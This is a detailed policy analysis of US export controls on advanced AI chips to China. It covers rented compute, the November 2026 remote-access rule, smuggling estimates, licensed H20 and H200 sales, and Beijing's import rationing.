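Chinese companies have obtained computing power abroad by having foreign subsidiaries buy chips and by renting chips that other companies own. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026. Purchases by subsidiaries needed a licence, but for about a year many sellers were unsure of that. Inspections are of limited use against these arrangements. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case staged replica servers because the real ones had gone to China. A Chinese company that uses its chips in Malaysia would not need replicas, because an inspector would find every server in place and running.

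### The AI Diffusion Rule and the doubt it left

The licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries dates from 17 November 2023. In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule revised the chip controls and added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

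The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export advanced chips to almost every country and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would each have had a default cap of 790 million TPP up to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. China and the other countries under an arms embargo would have remained shut out.

The Diffusion Rule's licence requirement was worldwide, so its drafters no longer needed a separate one for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buying the most powerful chips. They moved that requirement, which dated from 2023, from its own section of the EAR into the section containing the worldwide rule. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements, but it did not repeal the rule. This left the 2023 requirement in a section that BIS had said it would largely not enforce. Crowell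 & Moring describe the resulting uncertainty among exporters about whether the 2023 requirement still applied.

The cautious reading was the better one, because BIS's promise not to enforce covered only what was new, though BIS took a year to say so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion on 12 May 2026 when it found that the announcement was itself a "rule" and formally could not take effect until BIS had submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that the office cannot make BIS enforce anything.

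On 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sellers still needed a licence to supply these chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere outside the United States. In June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

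The guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators keep using and servicing their existing chips "until further notice". BIS did not define "bona fide". It also directed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own breaches. Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026) describes this as a possible sign of closer enforcement. On BIS's reading, anyone who had sold to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence during the year had broken the rules. BIS could fine those sellers, but a criminal conviction would be difficult because prosecutors would have to prove that the seller knew the sale was unlawful at a time when law firms were still writing about the confusion.

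### How many chips the subsidiaries bought

The usual figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips comes from one unnamed person, whom The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) describes as a chip industry source with deep knowledge of the supply chain. The article also says the real number is unclear. Asia Times later attributed the figure to "industry estimates".

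Nvidia disputes that the gap applied to its sales. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that an Nvidia official told Reuters the Commerce Department had already informed the company of the licence requirement by letter. AMD did not respond. Even if Nvidia is right, such a letter binds only the company that receives it, so the server makers and resellers that supply most data centres with Nvidia's chips would have had to work from the published rules.

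At the EarthMade price of about $280,000 for an eight-chip server, the estimated 200,000 chips would cost $7 billion, nearly three times what Company-1 spent on servers in two years. They would need about 250 megawatts of power before cooling. A trade of this size is possible, because a subsidiary that thought its purchases were legal could build openly, and Asia Times reports that Chinese firms rushed to fit out data centres in Singapore and Malaysia. But the source did not publicly explain how he or she reached the number. An unsigned, undated paper warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened" was circulating in Washington at the time, so somebody was campaigning to have the gap closed.

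The guidance did not address chips already sold. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* describes its aim as controlling future flows.

### Why renting was legal

A company that rents computing power sends its program and data to a data centre over a network and gets the results back the same way, while the chip stays where it is. The EAR control goods, software and technology, and BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was none of these. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that no one could lawfully sell to it without a licence.

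In May 2025 BIS warned that foreign firms that trained models for Chinese parties could be added to the Entity List if those models might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg note that this could happen even if nobody had broken an export rule. The January 2026 rule on the H200, published in the Federal Register, also required buyers to screen their remote users.

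Renting leaves the United States with more control than selling, because the operator can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. However, a developer that has finished training a model no longer needs the chips it trained on. It can download the weights, which for a 70-gigabyte model would fit on an ordinary laptop's drive.

### Who needs a licence under the November 2026 rule

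The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule requires a licence when someone exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, but it does not treat renting access to them as an export.

The sender needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country in group D:5. This includes indirect access, so selling the computing power to a Chinese user through a Singaporean reseller does not avoid the requirement. BIS will review applications case by case.

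The rule also requires a data centre's owner or operator to get a licence if the centre bought chips for local customers and later starts renting them to Chinese ones above the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original export. A firm abroad cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made machine. The EAR often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this control applies however small that share is.

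"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. The H100's TPP is 15,832, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The limit is roughly 330 of the newer B200 chips, or about 95 servers of H100s. Those H100 servers would cost about $27 million and draw about a megawatt.

That is small beside the largest American data centres, but it is enough to train a serious model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours of work on H800 chips, whose arithmetic speed is close to the H100's. A customer that stayed just under the limit would need about five months to do the same job:

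2,788,000 ÷ 757 chips ÷ 24 hours ≈ 153 days

The calculation leaves out failed experiments, and developers now use far more computing power for their best models. The limit will slow a company trying to compete with those models much more than one trying to repeat what DeepSeek did in 2024.

BIS counts computing power at one data centre or across "linked" ones, which work together over a network as a single system. A Chinese firm might try to rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model that way, because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but it could easily run finished models or divide small experiments among the operators.

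The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows its users. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. But a customer can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model, so an operator that relies on the exception needs some way to tell which the customer is doing. Many customers will not want anyone to inspect their programs.

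### The effective date and the 90 days

Two press accounts described the rule's timing differently, and the text of the rule supports neither. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule would take effect in 90 days. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reported that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales had 90 days to get a licence.

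- The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it, on 19 November 2026. A seller with a pending order needed any required licence from that day.
- Some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day allowance.
- The 90 days are for data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies before publication. To continue, they must have a licence by 17 February 2027, counting from the effective date.
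- The public can comment until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force.

A data centre has to obtain the licence within its 90 days, not just apply for it, so whether it meets the deadline depends partly on how fast BIS works. An operator that misses the deadline will "face future export restrictions", which is a vaguer threat than a fine. It would hurt a company that wants to keep buying American chips, but an operator that already has all the chips it needs might take the risk.

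Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's statements about past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". Operators had good reason to rely on the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which said that such access was not an export.

### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in these five countries, because BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the chips will go on to China. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

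Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the sender reports the transaction. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, with the chips without applying for a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply. The American company still cannot rent the chips freely to Chinese customers, because the control on remote access applies everywhere.

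The distinction is defensible because BIS can question an American company's managers and fine it at home. But the Super Micro case involves a senior officer of an American company, and the exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones whether or not they are more careful. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a less favorable US country group.

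The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after BIS had promised to. It also addressed another way for Chinese companies to get computing power, which is to set up a shell company abroad and have a foundry such as TSMC make chips they designed. In May Chris McGuire had complained that foundries no longer had to check carefully for such customers, Tolomia reports. BIS presumes that any advanced chip a foundry makes is a controlled data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. The new rule gives designers in restricted countries, or with parent companies there, fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

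### What an operator can find out about its users

The Bureau of Industry and Security now requires chip exporters, foundries and data centres to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone in China or the other listed places owns or controls them, even through other companies. This is easy when the customer is a subsidiary of Alibaba, but much harder when it is a Singaporean start-up with a nominee director, an investment fund behind it and ten customers of its own.

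An operator can check company registers, ask who is paying and compare what a customer rents with the size of its business. It can also check where users connect from, though a user in Beijing can route a connection through Tokyo. It usually cannot see who the final customer is when computing is sold through a chain of resellers. Officials can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so an operator cannot count on avoiding liability by asking no questions, but it may avoid liability if it asks sensible questions and is given convincing false answers.

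An official's visit helps even less with rented computing than with smuggling. The official can confirm that 758 chips are in the building, but the evidence of who uses them is in contracts, payment records and network logs, some of which belong to a reseller in another country.

The rule's origins are also unusual. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. BIS still has to answer questions about the rule and decide the applications. The timing suggests political pressure. Jensen Huang had resigned from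 Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head, according to Tang (2026) in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*.

### Estimates of smuggling

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published the best-known estimate of AI chip smuggling into China in June 2025, writing for the Center for a New American Security. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They based this on the cases that had become public and on judgements about how many had not, and the wide range reflects how little is known.

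The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington halted H20 sales. It based this on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. At $35,000 a chip, the price implied by the EarthMade order, that is nearly 29,000 chips. Black-market prices were probably higher, which would make the number of chips lower. Multiplying the $1 billion by four to estimate a yearly total would assume that the rush after a new restriction was typical.

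The criminal cases give a rough check on the lowest estimate, 10,000 chips in 2024. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro defendants diverted at least $510 million worth of servers in about three weeks of 2025. At $280,000 each, that would be about 1,800 servers containing some 14,600 chips, or fewer if many were expensive Blackwell models. If the allegation is true, one group may have moved about as many chips in three weeks as the estimate gives for all of 2024. Although the years differ, this suggests that the estimate is too low.

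None of these figures includes rented computing power. Adding the "hundreds of thousands" of chips that subsidiaries may have bought could count some chips twice, for instance if a subsidiary in Malaysia bought servers and then sent them to Shenzhen. Rented chips are even harder to count, because a developer may use 5,000 of them for two months and then stop. Rented use is better measured in hours of computing, but only the operators have those records.

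### BIS officers and end-use checks

BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in the mid-2020s. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that a single officer covered all of South-East Asia. In the early 2020s BIS completed roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year across all controlled products and countries.

The United States exports about $2 trillion worth of goods a year, so there was one check for every $1.3 billion to $2 billion of exports, though this ratio makes BIS look weaker than it is because most exports, such as oil, soya beans and aircraft parts, need no check on who uses them. AI servers are a better comparison. Company-1 alone bought nearly 9,000 of them in two years, and one officer could not have tested a useful share of those while also covering every other buyer from Bangkok to Jakarta.

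The November rule will add to BIS's workload. The agency now has to decide on applications for five countries with large data-centre industries, and on applications from operators that have Chinese customers and a February deadline.

### Checking a chip's location

The Chip Security Act, as introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved or that someone had tampered with it.

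One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so:

Maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make the chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner. To fake a nearby location, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from Singapore.

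A chip may also fail to respond because it is in a crate or on a network with no outside connection, as a military user's chip might well be. Missing responses would still have been useful in the Super Micro case. Thousands of servers that never reported from Company-1's data centre would have prompted questions months before auditors saw the replicas, although that would not have recovered the servers.

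Nvidia has argued against building backdoors or remote "kill switches" into chips because hackers could exploit them. That objection is strong against a switch that turns chips off but weaker against estimating a chip's location by timing a message, and Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had itself built optional software that does this. For supporters of licensed sales, a more serious problem is that tracking could put off Chinese buyers, though people who want no sales to China will not mind that. In July 2025, after American legislators had called for tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20.

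Location checks also don't detect rented computing, because a chip in Johor that is training a model for a company in Hangzhou would still report its location correctly.

The Chip Security Act had not become law by 8 December 2026. That day the House released the text of the defence bill, which would require companies to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

### A statute on remote access

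The Remote Access Security Act would address rented computing directly by amending ECRA to let BIS control remote access to a chip as it now controls exports of the chip. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026.

BIS's November rule already does part of what the bill would do, but it applies only when someone exports, re-exports or transfers a chip. It therefore seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia whose chips never left the country, and its application to chips sent abroad years ago could be challenged. The bill would let BIS require a licence for the computing service itself, wherever the chips were, and operators could no longer cite the 2009 opinion.

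American cloud companies could lose the most, since their Chinese customers could move to Alibaba's or Huawei's data centres. A broad law could also cover a student in Shanghai renting a single chip for an afternoon, so BIS would need a threshold much like the one it has just written. The bill would not make it easier to identify the end user behind a chain of resellers.

According to McGuire, the defence bill would oblige the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access, not just allow it to. The bill was not yet law on 8 December.

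### More money for BIS

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. The administration had asked for an increase of more than 50%. In February 2026, BIS announced a $252 million fine against Applied Materials, which is more than the bureau's whole budget, but BIS does not keep such fines.

Both refusing sales and licensing them require enforcement, so few people in the dispute oppose more money for it outright, but there are doubts about what the money would achieve. New agents take time to train, and officers abroad need the host government's cooperation to enter a building. Checking who rents a data centre's chips requires people who can read network logs and trace company ownership, and banks and cloud companies pay them better than BIS does.

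## What happened when the United States licensed sales to China

Since July 2025 the United States has licensed far more AI chips for China than Chinese companies appear to have received. Sales were delayed at first because exporters had to wait for US licences and then for a US rule. The Chinese government soon became the bigger obstacle. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 and later let in only small batches of the much faster H200.

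### The H20 after April 2025

Chinese companies were still buying the H20 in bulk when the Trump administration halted sales. Nvidia's results for the quarter ending 27 April 2025 include $4.6 billion of H20 sales from before the halt, and the company said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. Few buyers outside China wanted the slower H20. Nvidia had warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but it wrote down $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials.

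The government began issuing licences in July, and a few of Nvidia's Chinese customers received them, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter to 27 July. In August the administration said it would take 15 per cent of the revenue from licensed sales, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the government had "not published a regulation codifying such requirement". Nvidia left the H20 out of its forecast.

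China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July, and a social media account linked to state television later called the H20 unsafe. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors. On 12 August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had sent companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work. Later that month, Reuters reported that Nvidia had asked Foxconn, one of its suppliers, to suspend work on the chip.

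Chinese officials published no evidence of a backdoor, and Chinese companies had been using H20s for more than a year without public complaint from the regulator. The worry had some basis, though, given the American proposals to track exported chips. It also suited the Chinese government, which wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

In the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s, roughly 1 per cent of what it had sold in the quarter of the halt. According to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call, large orders never came, because of geopolitical issues and stronger competition in China. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, so Beijing's warnings evidently did not stop every licensed sale.

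### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS began approving licences that month, according to records that a House committee later released, although its published policy was still to presume denial. A new rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 gives case-by-case review to exporters that meet its conditions.

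The rule limits a chip's TPP to below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth to below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is only 81 points below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the limit to let it through. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of about 8,000. Memory counts towards the bandwidth limit wherever it sits, unless its traffic already counts as part of the chip's links, so a designer can't get under the limit by moving memory off the chip's package.

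An independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before export. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory choose a sample of chips to test. The laboratory checks their arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and link speed. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the seller or the buyer.

Testing would catch a Blackwell chip relabelled as an H200, but it does not show who will use the chip. It also brings Taiwan-made chips through American customs, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports.

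The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay an American order for any of its advanced chips, even a different model, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. Two months before the rule, Nvidia had told investors that cloud companies' capacity was sold out and that memory and foundry space were scarce, according to VectorShift. Nvidia could meet these conditions partly by selling H200s it had already made. The rule also allows for "normal lead times", which are long when chips are scarce.

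Exports to China and Macau may total no more than half of what the company has shipped to American customers. BIS measures both totals in TPP and compares sales of the same chip, so for the H200 this amounts to counting chips. Sales count from the day the chip first went on sale in the United States. If BIS applied the cap to all of the nearly 580,000 H200s it licensed, Nvidia must have shipped at least this many to Americans:

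580,000 ÷ 0.5 = 1,160,000

Read literally, the cap allows hundreds of thousands of H200s but close to zero H20s, even though the H20 is slower. Nvidia made the H20 for China, so it would have had few if any American sales to count. The cap also applies to each model separately, so it doesn't limit China's total. A third eligible chip would add a third allowance.

### Conditions on the Chinese buyer

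Applicants must confirm that the chips are not for a military or intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. No company on the Entity List may take part in the sale or use the chips over a network. The exporter must collect a description of how the buyer screens its customers and describe the physical security at the site where the chips will be.

If the buyer plans to rent out the chips, the exporter must also give BIS a list of remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. For a Chinese cloud company, the list could cover most of its customers. A list drawn up before the sale will go out of date as customers change. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the accuracy of what exporters certify, using whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not require officials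 to visit the data centre.

A less noticed condition applies when a buyer or user of the chips rents out computing power. The exporter must verify that that buyer or user will not share the weights of models trained on the chips with anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes models for anyone to download. Taken literally, the condition would stop it from publishing any model it trained on licensed H200s. Strict enforcement would undercut Jensen Huang's argument about Chinese open models, but the condition gives little protection if it isn't enforced.

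### Why re-exports still face a presumption of denial

The new policy covers only chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will deny licences for re-exports from other countries and for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Tencent therefore has a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shenzhen than in Singapore.

BIS gave no reason for this. One likely explanation is that its conditions assume the chips ship from the United States. The laboratory has to test them on American soil, and the government can charge its tariff only on chips that pass through American customs. A presumption of denial also discourages resellers in Malaysia, for example, from buying H200s for a supposed local data centre and later applying to send them on to China.

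The policy on subsidiaries is harder to explain. The administration may have wanted to take customers from Huawei inside China, where Huawei is strongest. BIS may also have wanted to keep Chinese companies from building large data centres in countries where they could buy American chips without Beijing's permission.

### The licences in the House records

Export licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish the applications for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, between December 2025 and May 2026.

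Nearly 580,000 of the approved chips were H200s, according to BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026). The other 300,000 or so were presumably AMD's. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). These four companies account for a little under a third of the total.

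All four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Licensing sales to them does not break the January rule, because BIS applies its own definition of a military end user and its own Entity List. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, reports that the Defense Department added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licences. Still, the Commerce Department licensed large sales to companies that the Defense Department considers linked to the Chinese military, and the customer screening did not prevent it.

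Some lesser-known buyers raise more basic doubts. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that the Commerce Department cleared a Beijing firm called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. A visit before approval would have found the empty office, though that alone does not prove that the firm would divert chips. Mast's committee also said that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some sales. Nobody has shown that these licensed chips reached a forbidden user.

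Haste may explain some of this, since staff need time to investigate each sale in a case-by-case review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The records mark the licences "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The records are good evidence of what Washington was willing to allow, but they do not confirm any deliveries.

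### How Beijing rationed the H200

In mid-January 2026, the week that BIS released its rule, Reuters reported that Chinese customs officials had told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country. BigGo Finance reports that China later began letting in small quantities.

On 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments of H200s and similar chips under the licences, and called the quantity "trivial", according to Quaggin (2026) in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*. His assessment covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland. Meanwhile, BIS was licensing more buyers, according to Li (2026) in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*.

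Chinese officials began to relent that month. They told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they might be allowed to buy a limited number of H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training models. Officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference. These details come from a report in The Information, cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

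That division makes sense for a government trying to build up its own chipmakers. Nvidia's better chips and software help most in training leading models. Companies can more easily run a finished model on slower chips, and inference gives Chinese manufacturers a large and steady market. Beijing could let its AI developers have some of the chips they needed most while reserving much of the demand for Huawei and its Chinese rivals.

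ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, under import licences that China granted case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company had to keep most of the chips it could buy under its American licence outside mainland China. James reports that each company could buy up to 100,000 chips, but the House records give 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

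In practice, "outside the mainland" mostly meant Hong Kong. Since 2020 BIS has treated Hong Kong as part of China for export licensing, so chips could go there under a licence for China. Sending them on to a Chinese company's data centre in Singapore would be a re-export, which BIS reviews with a presumption of denial. The two governments' policies therefore left few places where the chips could be sent.

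Two people cited by AsiaOne said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November. At 10 kilowatts for each eight-chip server, running them would take about 750 megawatts, excluding cooling, so Hong Kong's data centres could hardly run them all. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. For Tencent, 10,000 would be about 7 per cent of the number BIS had approved.

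Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200 chips. At the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $920,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. AsiaOne also reports that small quantities of the chips were reaching the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. Some sellers may have been evading Chinese import controls to bring in chips that the United States had licensed, whereas American prosecutors pursue smuggling that evades US export controls.

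Chinese ministries have not published their import policy or answered Reuters' questions about it, so most of what is known comes from unnamed sources. These sources agree that officials feared dependence on American technology.

In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules, at a total list price of more than $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers them, the sales will be worth far more than all its reported H200 sales to China.

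### From "trivial" shipments to $2.4 billion

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kessler had called shipments trivial four months earlier, and BigGo Finance was still describing sales as minimal in December. The table shows how sales changed and which government most limited them.

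| Quarter ending | Nvidia's sales of the chip to China | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion of H20s before the halt | Washington, from mid-April |
| 27 July 2025 | No H20s | Washington, until it resumed licensing in July |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Beijing |
| January and April 2026 | No H200 sales reported | Washington until it issued licences, then Beijing |
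| 26 July 2026 | H200s worth less than 1 per cent of data-centre revenue | Beijing |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products | Beijing |
| January 2027 (forecast) | None | Nvidia, which stopped shipping |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from timing. Kessler spoke in July, before Chinese officials had allowed the deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. In August Nvidia confirmed for the first time that it had sold some H200s to Chinese customers. Its total revenue for the quarter to 26 July was $96.2 billion, so sales of less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue were worth less than $1 billion. The $2.4 billion is for the following three months.

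The sales seem to have surprised Nvidia too, though it may have been cautious. BigGo Finance reports that it had just written down $400 million of excess H200 stock. Its August forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the quarter, but they brought in $2.4 billion.

People also mean different things by "negligible". Licensed sales to China made up only 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, but they were 48 times larger than H20 sales in the same quarter a year earlier.

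Nvidia has not published how many chips the $2.4 billion covers. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 each, it would be about 70,000 to 95,000, or between an eighth and a sixth of the H200s that BIS had licensed by May. That fits reasonably well with reports that several companies received 10,000 each, if some of the rest went to smaller buyers or stayed in Hong Kong.

The reported stockpile is much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia earned less than $3.4 billion from H200s in the two quarters when it sold them. If that money had paid for all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, each would have cost less than $6,000, which is implausible. The stockpile is also larger than the number of H200s licensed by May, and Kessler's testimony implies that nearly all of it arrived after mid-July.

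BIS may have approved more licences after May, and Nvidia may have sent chips to Hong Kong before Chinese customers paid for them or accepted delivery. The estimate may also be too high. It comes from two unnamed people, while the $2.4 billion revenue figure comes from a company that could face legal penalties if it misled investors. The revenue figure is therefore the better guide to how many H200s Chinese companies had bought, though some of the chips may not have reached the mainland.

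### Nvidia stops shipping in November 2026

Kress announced the $2.4 billion and the end of the sales in the same call. "We are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China," she said, according to AsiaOne, which reported that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt would be permanent. Nvidia again assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China when it forecast $130 billion in revenue for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which cites the company's filing.

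Politics may have played a part. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that Nvidia's China sales had come under heavier scrutiny after the revelations about Huang, who had resigned the week before. The Commerce Department had announced its new restrictions on rented computing the day before the call. Harvey Jones, the new chairman of Nvidia's board, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The company also said it would set up a board committee on national security and export controls.

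Commercially, too, Nvidia had little to gain by sending more H200s until Beijing let them in, if hundreds of thousands were already waiting in Hong Kong. These sales made up about 2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, so a company in political trouble could give them up at modest cost.

No public order from Washington required the halt, and Beijing was letting in more chips than in the spring. Kress's announcement concerned new shipments, so it did not settle what would happen to any licensed chips already in Hong Kong. If Chinese companies own those chips and the licences allow it, the companies need only Beijing's permission to bring them into the mainland.

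## How much licensed chips add to China's AI capacity

If all the H200s that BIS licensed had reached China, they would have raised the country's AI computing power by roughly a quarter. Those that Nvidia sold there raised it by a few per cent. Both figures depend on outside estimates, because neither government publishes a count of the AI chips in China. The sales' effect on Chinese chipmakers is less clear, although in 2026 Huawei had enough customers but too little memory for its chips.

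### How the chips compare

Huawei's newest AI chip is the Ascend 950. One version, the 950PR, went into mass production in early 2026, and Huawei planned to release another with faster memory, the 950DT, in the last quarter of the year. The table compares both with the H20, the H200 and the B300, one of Nvidia's fastest Blackwell chips. Most of the figures for the Ascends and the B300 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

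| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations (trillions per second) | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 0.15 | 96 | 4,000 | $12,000–15,000 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 1.0 | 141 | 4,800 | $25,000–35,000 |
| B300 | about 4,500 | 2.3 | 288 | 8,000 | $40,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 0.5 | 144 | 4,000 | $20,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 0.5 | 128 | 1,600 | not known |

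Chinese distributors quoted the H20 price range in 2024. The H200 range is an assumed export price, and Epoch AI assumed the prices of the B300 and the 950DT.

On paper, the 950DT has half the H200's arithmetic speed and five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. It matches the H20's memory bandwidth and has more than three times its arithmetic speed. The objection Moolenaar's committee raised in July 2025, that the H20 was significantly better than any Chinese chip, would be much weaker today.

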